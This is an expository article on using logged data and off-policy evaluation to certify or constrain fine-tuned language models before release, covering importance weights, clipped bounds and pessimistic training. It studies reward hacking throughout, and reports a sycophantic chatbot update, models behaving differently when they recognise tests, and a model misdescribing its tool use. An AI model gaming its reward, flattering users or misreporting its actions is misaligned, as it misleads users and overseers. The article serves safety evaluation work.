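# Certifying fine-tuned policies with off-policy evaluation before deployment

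## The decision before release and the quantities involved

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods that use records of what one decision rule did to estimate how well a different rule would perform. The methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour. Researchers in that field use the word "policy" for a decision rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy in this sense, with prompts as the situations and responses as the actions. So when a company updates a chatbot, it can, at least in principle, use these methods to estimate how good the new model will be from thousands of the old model's responses.

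*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages by which developers usually produce the new model. They start with a model trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on examples of good responses. They then show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, and use those choices to train a reward model, which scores responses in place of a human judge. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The model before this last stage is the base policy, π₀, and the model after it is the new policy, π. The developers have many logged responses from π₀ and must decide whether to release π.

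An estimate of the new policy's average reward may be wrong by an unknown amount. A certificate, by contrast, is a number computed from data that lies below that average with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, at most one data set in twenty would give a number that is too high.

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the results of offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

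### Reward hacking

The true reward is the quality that developers care about, and a reward model only approximates it. Developers accept the approximation because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Problems arise when training optimises the policy heavily for the reward model's score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a good fit to the preference data does not prevent them, since optimisation steers the policy toward responses with high predicted reward whether or not people like them. The resulting responses are typically repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated.

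Reward hacking means that the new policy scores higher than the base policy under the reward model but lower in true reward. The comparison with the base policy comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), who point out in *Correlated Proxies* that a definition needs a threshold, because a policy can fall short of the best possible result without hacking the reward. They also require that the two rewards correlate on the base policy's behaviour. One of their examples is a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally, but a policy that optimised it did worse on commute times than the base policy.

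Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The base policy mostly gives A, which is mediocre, and often gives B, which is better. It gives C 1% of the time, a bad response that the reward model scores too highly.

| Response | Base probability | New probability | Reward-model score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

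The base policy's average score is 0.70 × 0.4 + 0.29 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.463, and the new policy's is 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.6 + 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.71. Replacing the scores with the true rewards in the last column gives an average of 0.455 for the base policy and 0.31 for the new one. The new policy has a much higher score but a lower true reward, so this is reward hacking by the definition above.

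An ordinary check of the reward model would have given little warning, because the model is exactly right on 99 of every 100 base responses. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error on the base policy's responses. Here that error is 0.01 × 0.8² = 0.0064, which looks excellent. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study the same pattern in AI judges that are accurate on typical outputs but overrate a few rare ones. Ordinary samples seldom include those rare outputs, so recalibrating with expert labels on such samples leaves the error in place, and training then concentrates on the overrated outputs.

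### Why look to the logs

The oldest motive for off-policy evaluation is to avoid the danger of running a bad policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, had in mind settings such as patient diagnosis, automatic anaesthetic dosing and online advertising, where a bad policy does harm or loses money as soon as it runs. This motive is weaker for language models because developers can use direct sampling, in which they generate and score responses from the new policy in a test, without showing them to users.

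Getting people to judge the fresh responses is expensive. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) therefore ask, in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, whether human feedback on one model's responses can be used to evaluate another model. In some fields the judges are scarce professionals. Dandapanthula and colleagues give the examples of a physician who reviews a drafted clinical note and a lawyer who verifies a brief. If the physician has already reviewed ten thousand notes from the old model, it would be wasteful not to use those reviews to evaluate the new one.

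Logs also contain real users' prompts, which are hard to imitate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified real traffic as a test 5.4% of the time, but classified traditional evaluations as tests almost always. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI's remedy keeps the logged prompts but replaces the old model's responses with new ones from the candidate model. GPT-5.2 classified these replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, about the same as real traffic. OpenAI found that auditing such replays would have caught one form of reward hacking before release, in which a model used its browser tool as a calculator and presented the action as a search.

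Logs are worth keeping for their real prompts, but those prompts are a poor reason to rely on the old responses. Using logs alone to evaluate a new policy is most justified when people have already judged the old responses and lack the resources to judge new ones.

### Importance weights and the distance between policies

Old responses can stand in for new ones only after reweighting. The importance weight of a logged response y to a prompt x is the new policy's probability of that response divided by the base policy's:

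w(x, y) = π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the weight of a whole response is the product of one ratio per token. Thomas and colleagues likewise multiply ratios over a policy's successive actions. In the toy case, the weights are 0.20/0.70 ≈ 0.29 for response A, 0.30/0.29 ≈ 1.03 for response B and 0.50/0.01 = 50 for response C.

To estimate the new policy's average reward from n logged responses, one multiplies the reward r of each response by its weight and takes the mean:

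(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ, yᵢ) r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

This estimate is exactly right when averaged over all the logs the base policy might have produced, because π₀ × (π/π₀) = π. The only condition is that the base policy gives some probability to every response the new policy can produce. If the base policy never produces a response, the logs contain no evidence about it, and weighting cannot correct for that.

An estimate that is correct on average can still be far off for a single log. Suppose the developers have a log of 100 responses to the toy prompt. About 37% of such logs contain no copy of response C, and the estimated score is then near 0.26. Another 37% contain exactly one copy and give an estimate near the correct value, 0.71. The remaining 26% contain two or more copies and give about 1.16 or higher, although no response scores above 0.9.

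The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures this instability. It is the variance of the weights under the base policy. Since the weights average 1 there,

χ² = E_π₀[(w − 1)²]

where E_π₀ means the average over the base policy's responses. Closely tied to it is the coverage coefficient, written C, which the literature also calls concentrability. It is the average weight under the new policy:

C = E_π[w] = E_π₀[w²] = 1 + χ²

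The second expression equals the first because averaging over π is the same as averaging over π₀ with one more factor of w. If the two policies are identical, C = 1. In the toy case the coefficient is 0.20 × 0.29 + 0.30 × 1.03 + 0.50 × 50 ≈ 25.4, of which the response labeled C contributes 25. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, include a factor of one half in χ², so they write the same coefficient as C = 1 + 2χ².

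The distance that developers most often control is a different one, the KL divergence. It is the average logarithm of the weight under the new policy, in units called nats when the logarithm is natural:

KL = E_π[log w]

Chittepu and colleagues describe standard fine-tuning as maximising the average reward-model score minus β times the KL divergence, where the developers choose β. The toy policy's KL divergence is 0.20 × log 0.29 + 0.30 × log 1.03 + 0.50 × log 50 ≈ 1.72 nats. Its score is 0.247 higher than the base policy's and its penalty is 1.72β, so it beats the base policy on the penalised objective whenever β is below about 0.14.

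The logarithm in the KL divergence reduces the effect of rare responses with large weights. A weight of 50 enters the coverage coefficient as 50 but the KL divergence as 3.9. *Importance Sampling* (2015), a theoretical study of reweighting, gives the inequality C ≥ e^KL. This bounds the coefficient only from below, so a modest KL divergence does not prove that coverage is good. For the toy policy, the inequality guarantees only that the coefficient is at least 5.6, less than a quarter of its actual value.

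Finally, the effective sample size, or ESS, translates the weights into a number of responses. As a fraction of the logs it is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / (n Σ wᵢ²) ≈ 1/C

with the approximation holding for large n. If all weights are equal, the ESS is 100%. If k of the n responses share one weight and the rest have weight zero, it is k/n. For the toy policy it is 1/25.4, or about 4%, so that 1,000 logged responses are worth roughly 39 from the new policy itself.

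This is a rule of thumb, and its accuracy depends on the estimator. Thirty-nine direct samples would give the average score with a standard error of about 0.03. The plain reweighted mean of 1,000 logged responses has a standard error of 0.14, far worse than the rule suggests, because a log with a few extra copies of response C has too much total weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n corrects for this and reduces the standard error to about 0.03. It also introduces a small bias, but *Importance Sampling* shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

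### What a bound can be about

The "reward" in a certificate can be the reward-model score or the true reward, and the choice matters more than any of the statistics above.

A bound on the average score is the easiest to get, since the reward model can score any number of logged responses without human help. The toy policy's average score is 0.71. A lower bound of 0.60 would be correct and would show that the average score had improved on the base policy's 0.463, even though the true reward had fallen.

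The release decision requires a lower bound on the policy's average true reward. The weights are the same, but someone has to supply true rewards for the logged responses, including the rare copies of response C. The toy policy's true reward is 0.31, so a valid method will return a lower bound above the base policy's 0.455 with probability at most δ. A correct lower bound above the base policy's true reward rules out reward hacking by definition.

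The remaining target is the gap, the average score minus the average true reward, for which the useful bound is an upper one. The gap is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 for the base policy and 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the new one. This fifty-fold increase equals the weight of response C, the only response on which the two rewards differ. Subtracting an upper bound on the gap from a lower bound on the score gives a lower bound on the true reward. For example, if the score is at least 0.60 and the gap is at most 0.45, the true reward is at least 0.15. If each bound fails with probability at most δ, both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prefer χ² to the KL divergence because, in their analysis, χ² measures how far a reward model's accuracy on base responses carries over to another policy.

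Direct sampling does not remove the distinction. A developer can estimate the new policy's average score almost exactly by scoring a million of its responses with the reward model, but this gives no information about the gap.

Researchers differ on how a developer should gain assurance about a new policy. Thomas and colleagues hold that reweighted logs alone can give a lower bound on performance good enough to justify running the policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues would use pessimism, scoring a policy by the worst value the data still allow, to keep the new policy where the base policy's data cover it. Chittepu and colleagues, who include Thomas, run a safety test on the trained model itself, using held-out prompts, and return the model only if a high-confidence bound on its harmfulness is low enough.

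## The case for certifying from logged data

The first argument for certifying from logged data is that the method assumes little. Reweighting logged conversations doesn't require a simulator of users, whose errors would carry over into the prediction and be of unknown size. The probability of a logged conversation is the probability of what the user wrote times the probability of what the model wrote. Given the conversation so far, the user's part is the same under the old and new policies, so it cancels from the importance weight and leaves only the ratios of the two models' probabilities. A developer who has both models can compute these ratios however unpredictable the users are.

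Chandak, Niekum and colleagues show in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* that the reweighted estimate stays valid even when the system has only partial information about its situation and when events long past affect what happens next. They also warn that the estimate's variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

Thomas and colleagues prove that a lower bound stays valid even if the base policy cannot produce some of the new policy's responses. They scale rewards so that none is negative. A response the base policy never gives then adds nothing to the reweighted average, which can only make the average too low. Missing responses can therefore lead the developer to reject a good policy, but not to certify a bad one.

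One remaining assumption is that the future resembles the past. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) note in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that their guarantees are only approximate otherwise. Advertisers often retrain their policies every day because users change. A chatbot's users also change what they ask for, so a certificate based on last spring's prompts applies only to the mix of prompts users sent then.

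### Why standard bounds fail on reweighted data

The coverage coefficient C limits how far the estimate can stray. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the variance of one reweighted reward is at most the average of its square, E[w²r²], which is at most E[w²] = C. Averaging n independent responses divides this by n:

Var(estimate) ≤ C/n

Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018) prove a general version in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, where the right-hand side is multiplied by the square of the largest reward. In the toy case from the previous section, the largest score is 0.9 and C is 25.4, so the limit is about 20.5/n, only slightly above the actual variance of 19.9/n.

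A certificate also needs a guarantee about how often the estimate is far too high. The textbook tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which takes the sample mean and subtracts

b √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where b is the largest value that a single observation could take. Scores in the toy case never exceed 0.9, but a reweighted score can be as high as 50 × 0.9 = 45. With 10,000 logged responses and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.55 from an expected average of 0.71. The resulting bound, 0.16, is far below the base policy's 0.463.

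Empirical Bernstein bounds do better because their main term depends on the sample variance, and the range b appears only in a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This is enough when b is 45, but not when a policy takes many steps, because the largest possible weight multiplies at each step while typical weights stay small.

Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the problem on mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They collected 100,000 trajectories (complete runs) of 20 steps each from a mediocre policy and used them to evaluate a better one. The largest possible reweighted return was about 10^9.4, but the largest observed was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703. Both bounds are valid but useless, because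 the true return lies between 0 and 1.

The largest possible weight may not even be finite. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes that the weights can have infinite variance even for simple families of policies. Metelli and colleagues give the example of policies that draw actions from a bell curve, where the weights have no upper limit if the new curve is wider than the old one. Their bound requires only that C be finite. For rewards between 0 and 1, it subtracts √((1 − δ)C / δn) from the estimate, which gives a lower bound of 0.49 for the toy policy at 10,000 responses, so the policy passes. But the developer has to know C, and requiring more confidence lowers the bound sharply, because the subtracted term contains 1/δ rather than its logarithm. At δ = 0.01, the same data give a bound of only 0.21.

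### The clipped bound

Thomas and colleagues solved the problem by clipping. Let Xᵢ = wᵢrᵢ be the reweighted reward of the i-th logged response, and choose a threshold c. The derivation is short:

1. Replace each Xᵢ by Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). No value goes up, so the mean of Y is at most the mean of X, which is the new policy's average reward. Any lower bound on the mean of Y is therefore also a lower bound on the average reward.
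2. Every Yᵢ lies between 0 and c, however large the original weights were. Dividing by c gives values between 0 and 1, to which the empirical Bernstein bound applies.
3. Multiplying by c again gives the certificate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's average reward is at least

Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ is the average of the clipped values and V is their sample variance. The largest possible weight has disappeared from the formula, and c has taken its place.

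Choosing c involves a trade-off, because a high threshold makes the last term large and a low one discards much of the reward. Developers cannot try every c on the data and keep the one with the highest bound, since that would favour thresholds that suit the sample by chance. Thomas and colleagues use one twentieth of the data to predict which c will give the highest bound, then compute the bound on the rest. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result a safety certificate and stresses that it is valid only if the threshold is fixed independently of the evaluation sample. If rewards can be negative, as many reward models' scores can, the developer must first shift them by a known lower limit.

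On the mountain-car data the best threshold was around 100, and the clipped bound was the highest of the four that Thomas and colleagues compared:

| Method | What it depends on | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped bound | Chosen threshold and sample variance | 0.154 |
| Anderson's inequality | Largest value in the sample | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Largest possible value and sample variance | −129,703 |
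| Hoeffding | Largest possible value | −5,831,000 |

Anderson's inequality also doesn't depend on the largest possible value, but it requires all the logs to come from a single policy. The clipped bound allows logs from several policies, which suits a company whose logs span many versions of a model.

For the toy policy, suppose the sample averages equal their expected values, and set c = 45 so that the threshold clips nothing. With 10,000 logged responses the bound is

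0.71 − 0.12 − 0.04 ≈ 0.55

This is above 0.463, so the new policy passes on reward-model score, but the toy policy's true reward is lower than the base policy's. Solving the formula for the confidence instead of the bound gives about 99.9% confidence that the reward-model score has improved.

With 1,000 responses the bound falls to −0.06. Clipping at 1 raises it to 0.24, still below the 0.463 needed to certify the new policy. More data could not raise the bound above 0.463 at that clipping threshold, because each copy of response C counts for 1 instead of 45 and the clipped average is only 0.27. The new policy's advantage lies almost entirely in response C, so the logs have to contain enough copies of it. At c = 45 the bound passes 0.463 at roughly 5,000 responses, about 50 of them copies of C.

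Thomas and colleagues' second experiment used a simulator trained on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement using 31 features of the user. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 steps and the new one about 0.086, as the researchers confirmed by running each policy a million times in the simulator. Using 2 million of the old policy's trajectories, the clipped bound certified that the new policy's value was at least 0.077 at 95% confidence. With 5 million, the certified value rose to 0.0803. Hoeffding's inequality never gave a bound above −22.

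This is good evidence that the method can work at a realistic scale, since the site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. But the method needed 2 million records to certify any improvement from a change whose true improvement was 12%. The policies also chose between only two options at each of 20 steps, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each of several hundred steps.

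Later researchers have kept the approach and refined it. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) studies smooth alternatives to the hard cut at c, and still defends importance weighting for high-stakes uses because it is unbiased and comes with guarantees. Chandak and colleagues extend the bounds beyond the average. They reweight the logs to estimate what fraction of the new policy's returns fall below a given level, bound that fraction at several levels with Thomas and colleagues' method, and join the results into a band that contains the whole distribution with high probability. The band gives bounds on the median or on the average of the worst 5% of cases. A developer who worries about rare, very bad responses would learn more from these bounds than from a bound on the mean.

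### Choosing a policy and testing it

The clipped bound holds for one policy that the developer chose without looking at the test data. A fine-tuning run saves many checkpoints (copies of the model at successive stages of training), and testing them all on the same data and releasing whichever passes voids the guarantee. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas and colleagues) explains why. Each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability up to δ, so testing two policies can give an error rate of up to 2δ. With 20 checkpoints and δ = 0.05, the bound on the error rate is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which guarantees nothing. If each test had a 5% error rate and the tests were independent, 20 bad checkpoints would produce at least one false pass 64% of the time.

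Their algorithm divides the logs instead. It uses one fifth to select a single candidate, the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass the test. It then tests that candidate once on the remaining four fifths. If the lower bound is at least as high as the performance the user requires, usually the base policy's, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the base policy stays in place.

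For a language model, this means developers must keep the test logs out of training. If they fine-tune the new policy on the logged responses they later reweight, the policy will learn to favour responses that happened to score well in that sample, and the bound will tend to be too high.

Thomas and colleagues also tried replacing the clipped bound with Student's t-test or the bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty of an average by repeatedly resampling the data. Both need less data, but neither has an exact guarantee. On mountain car, the clipped bound first produced a safe improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 when cross-validation guided the search, whereas the bootstrap needed as few as 50. The algorithm was set to allow a 5% error rate, but it wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of mountain-car cases and never did so in the other two tasks. In a separate simulation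 with long-tailed data, the clipped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials at each sample size, while the bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%.

These figures suggest that the rigorous bound wastes a lot of data. The approximate tests are attractive because they need less, but the evidence for them comes from small problems, and a developer who relies on them gives up the rigorous guarantee that makes a certificate worth having.

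A developer can validly test several checkpoints by dividing the permitted error among them. For 20 checkpoints at an overall δ of 0.05, each test uses δ = 0.0025. This lowers the clipped bound only modestly, because the bound depends on δ through a logarithm. The toy policy's bound at 10,000 responses falls from 0.55 to 0.48, which still passes. The developer has to fix the list of checkpoints before looking at the test logs, which rules out training more after a failure and testing again on the same logs.

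Thomas and colleagues knowingly broke this rule in Daedalus2, a version of their repeated algorithm that keeps old test data for later tests. The result of each test influences which policy runs next, which influences the next candidate, so the old data help choose the policy they are then used to test. The researchers argue that this bias is small compared with how conservative the clipped bound is, and that the larger test set is worth it. That may well have been true in their experiments, where errors were very rare, but it is harder to accept for a company that reuses one set of logs for years of releases.

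Both remedies struggle when improvements are small and candidates are many. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025) observe in *SNPL* that the policy that looks best on one part of the data then often fails on the other, while correcting for every candidate makes each test weak. They use a selection rule that depends only slightly on any single record, an idea from the study of data privacy. Because the selection reveals little about the particular sample, they can choose and test policies on the whole data set with only a limited correction. In an application to personalised text messages, this raised the detection rate by up to 300% for policies that met their safety conditions.

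In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) use half of the data to find a set of policies that all look nearly optimal, then let the candidate policy abstain where those policies disagree. A small bonus for abstaining, p, controls how often it does so. With a fixed positive bonus, the learner's shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/n, rather than the usual 1/√n without a bonus.

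To turn this into a safe improvement, they use the base policy for the abstained cases. They produce one candidate for each of five values of p, divide δ among the candidates, and return the first whose lower bound on the improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. With 1,000 or more records, the method found improvements more often than either version of Thomas and colleagues' algorithm that they tried. With 500 or fewer, it did worse than picking the policy with the best estimate and then testing that policy.

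Their theory covers choices between two treatments, so it does not carry over directly to free text. The idea is still useful for a model release, because a company could use the new model only for the kinds of prompts that the logs cover well and keep the old one for the rest.

### Certifying while the data arrive

Checking a growing log repeatedly causes the same problem as testing several policies. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, describe an analyst who computes a confidence interval, finds it promising but inconclusive, and collects more data. The final sample size then depends on the earlier results, so the interval is no longer valid. Thomas and colleagues did the same in the marketing study. At 2 million trajectories the certified improvement was too small to justify the cost of a new policy, so they collected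 3 million more and computed the bound again. If each bound has 95% confidence, the guarantee that both hold is only 90%.

The remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Waudby-Smith and colleagues build these without knowing the largest possible weight. In their example, a trial assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1000. Nearly all the weights are 5, but a method based on the worst case would have to allow for 1,000. Their method adapts to the observed variance instead. Because the intervals hold at every sample size, a company can check the bound as logs come in and switch to the new policy as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which researchers call gated deployment.

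Such sequences often come from a betting game, as in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021). Suppose a sceptic claims that the new policy is no better than the base policy. For each logged episode, let

X = (w − 1) r

Each episode gives a value X, whose average is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's. If the sceptic is right that the new policy is no better, this average is zero or less. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before seeing each episode, picks a stake λ small enough that the wealth can never go below zero. The episode then multiplies the wealth by 1 + λX. If the sceptic is right, these bets are fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however many episodes there are. With δ = 0.05, the developer can certify the new policy once the wealth reaches 20.

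Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, works out how fast any such method can be. The answer depends on a number, K*. Consider all the imaginary worlds in which the new policy is no better than the base policy. These worlds may differ from the real one in how users behave or what rewards follow, but not in the base policy's action probabilities, which are known. For each such world, the KL divergence measures how much evidence against it one logged episode provides on average. K* is the smallest of these values, so it belongs to the world that is hardest to rule out. Wang proves that every valid certifier needs, on average, at least

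log(1/δ) / K*

episodes. The result holds for every δ and for every method that uses the same logs.

In the toy case, the imaginary world that is hardest to rule out is one in which 56% of the copies of response C score 0 instead of 0.9. Both policies would then average 0.458. The logs from that world would differ from the real ones only on response C, which makes up 1% of the logs, so K* is only 0.01 × log(1/0.44) ≈ 0.0082. At δ = 0.05, the minimum number of logged responses is log(20)/0.0082, or about 365.

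A gambler who bets only on X loses a little money whenever the common response A appears, because A's weight is below 1, and so must keep the stake small. The optimal gambler for this case cancels those losses with a second, fair bet on which response will appear, which is possible because the developer knows that the base policy gives A exactly 70% of the time. The wealth then stays the same on A and B, multiplies by 2.27 on each copy of C that scores 0.9, and drops to zero if a copy of C scores 0. It passes 20 at the fourth copy, after about 400 responses on average. Betting on X alone would take at least 1,160, and the clipped bound takes about 5,000.

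The odds are not known in advance, so Wang's certifier estimates them from the episodes already seen and bets accordingly. As δ shrinks, its average stopping time approaches the theoretical minimum. Wang compared it with older methods on small artificial problems. One was a memory task, in which a cue sometimes appears at the start and the new policy has to remember it through several distracting steps before making a final choice. The others were random decision trees and Tiger, a standard puzzle in which an agent listens at two doors to work out which hides a tiger. The table gives the median number of episodes at δ = 0.001 for three cases, next to the theoretical minimum for the average.

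| Problem | Minimum | Wang's certifier | Betting on X alone | Clipped bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory task, no delay | 25 | 31 | 52 | 1,024 |
| Memory task, two steps of delay | 151 | 200 | 442 | 4,096 |
| Random tree | 2,349 | 3,647 | 8,474 | 65,536 |

Part of the clipped bound's disadvantage comes from how Wang ran it, checking it only at sample sizes that doubled each time and correcting for the repeated checks. But a gap of 18 to 33 times between it and Wang's certifier is too large for that to be the whole explanation. Wang's certifier was faster and still kept false certificates under the 5% limit. In worlds chosen to make them as likely as possible, it issued a false certificate in 2.5% of runs, and the clipped bound issued none.

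The certifier in the table has to list every possible episode, which rules it out for language models. On Tiger, a single run with six or more steps did not finish in 15 minutes. Wang also gives a version that processes one episode at a time and needs only a limit on the probability ratio at each step. He tested it on a task with up to 40 distracting steps, which has far too many possible episodes to list. With 40 distracting steps and an advantage of 0.05 for the new policy, it needed a median of about 8,000 episodes to certify the policy. When the advantage was 0.02, it certified the policy in only 60% of runs of up to 65,536 episodes. Neither version has been tried on text.

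Wang's theorem also shows that no choice of estimator changes K*. Researchers have put much effort into estimators with lower variance, especially doubly robust ones, which combine importance weights with a model that predicts the reward. A good estimator can bring a certificate closer to the minimum, but going below it takes new data or extra assumptions about the world. On the memory task, for example, assuming that the distracting steps have no effect made certification up to 13 times faster in theory, but a certifier that relied on this gave a false certificate every time Wang ran it in a world chosen to violate the assumption.

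Sometimes no amount of logged data is enough. If the base policy never takes some of the new policy's actions, the logs cannot rule out that those actions earn the worst possible reward. The new policy can then be certified only if it would still be better than the base policy even if they did. Wang generated 40 random problems with such gaps, and in 26 of them no amount of data could certify the new policy. The new policy was in fact better in 18 of those 26.

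## The case for staying where the data are: concentrability and pessimism

A developer who cannot certify a new policy from their logs can instead train one that the logs do cover. Two papers from overlapping groups make the case for this. Huang, Zhan and colleagues study how to train such a policy, and Huang, Block and colleagues study how to choose among several responses from a model without retraining it. Both start from the fact that developers fit a reward model to judgements of the base policy's responses, so the reward model's accuracy on the new policy's responses depends on how well the base responses cover them.

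### How the reward model's error carries over

Let Δ be the size of the reward model's error on a response, meaning the distance between its score and the true reward. A short derivation limits the average of Δ under the new policy:

1. Reweighting turns an average over the new policy into one over the base policy, so E_π[Δ] = E_π₀[wΔ].
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Hence E_π₀[wΔ] ≤ √(E_π₀[w²] × E_π₀[Δ²]).
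3. The first factor is the coverage coefficient C. The second is the reward model's mean squared error on base responses, written ε².

The result is

E_π[Δ] ≤ √(C × ε²)

In the toy case the reward model's root-mean-square error on base responses is 0.08, and C is 25.4. The inequality bounds the average error under the new policy at 0.403, and the actual error is 0.40. They are this close because the reward model's only mistake is on the response with by far the largest weight. If a mistake with the same mean square had been on response A instead, the bound would be the same, but the actual error would be only 0.02. Since training concentrates on overrated responses, it is safer to plan for an error close to the bound.

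No method that picks responses using only the base policy and the reward model can avoid the dependence on C. For any such method and any limit on C of at least 16, Huang, Block and colleagues construct a case where the method's true reward is lower than that of some policy within the limit by at least a quarter of √(C × ε²).

The inequality is exact, but it uses the true mean squared error, which a developer has to estimate from labelled responses. A sample of 100 labelled responses to the toy prompt has a 37% chance of including no copy of response C, in which case the estimated error and the bound are both zero. With 1,000 labels, the chance of missing C falls to about 1 in 23,000.

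Laidlaw and colleagues reach a related bound from the correlation between the two rewards, which the next section takes up.

### Covering one policy or all of them

Subtracting √(C × ε²) from a policy's score gives its pessimistic value, the lowest true reward that the inequality allows. The table compares four policies for the toy prompt.

| Policy | C | Score | Pessimistic value | True reward |
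|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0.463 | 0.383 | 0.455 |
| Always response B | 3.4 | 0.60 | 0.451 | 0.60 |
| New policy | 25.4 | 0.71 | 0.307 | 0.31 |
| Always response C | 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In this case, the policy with the highest score is the worst one, and a developer who picks the highest pessimistic value instead gets the best. In general, the true reward of a policy chosen this way falls short of any rival's by at most 2√(C × ε²), where C is the rival's own coefficient, however badly the logs cover the other candidates. This holds because the chosen policy's true reward is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the rival's pessimistic value, and the rival's pessimistic value is at most 2√(C × ε²) below its true reward.

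Researchers call this kind of guarantee single-policy concentrability because the data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. A learner that simply maximises the score may choose any candidate, so its guarantee depends on the largest coefficient C among all of them, which is all-policy concentrability. On the toy prompt, the largest coefficient is 100, for the policy that always gives response C, while matching the policy that always gives response B requires a coefficient of only 3.4.

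The bound also applies to the base policy, for which C = 1, so the pessimistic choice can be at most 2ε worse than the base policy. In the toy case this allows a loss of 0.16, over a third of the base policy's true reward, so the strength of the protection depends on the reward model's accuracy. The table also shows that choosing a good policy is easier than certifying one. The policy that always gives response B has a pessimistic value of 0.451, just under the base policy's true reward of 0.455, so the inequality selects it but doesn't prove that it improves on the base policy.

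Some papers define concentrability by the largest importance weight instead of the average one. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines single-policy and all-policy versions of this largest weight. For the toy policy, the largest weight is 50 and the average is 25.4. The gap can be much wider. If fine-tuning raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, the largest weight is at least 1,000, but that response adds only 1 to the average.

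### Why a KL penalty is too weak

The trouble with standard fine-tuning's KL penalty is how the best policy under it responds to a high score. Its weights are proportional to e^(score/β), so they grow exponentially. If the penalty is (β/2)χ² instead, the weights grow in a straight line:

w = max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The table gives the best policy for the toy prompt under each penalty, with β = 0.1.

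| Penalty | Response A | Response B | Response C | Score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| χ² | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The KL penalty leads to reward hacking here, while the χ² penalty raises the true reward above the base policy's 0.455. The same β does not make the two penalties equally strict, so a fairer comparison uses the best β for each. The KL penalty then reaches a true reward of 0.48 and the χ² penalty reaches 0.56, out of a maximum of 0.60 for any policy.

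The χ² penalty works because it stands in for the error bound. The square root of a product is at most half the sum of its factors, so

√(C × ε²) ≤ βC/2 + ε²/(2β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by score minus βC/2 gives the same order as ranking them by a valid lower bound on true reward. Ranking by such a lower bound is called pessimism. The KL divergence can't replace C in this penalty, because a policy's C can be far larger than you would expect from its KL divergence.

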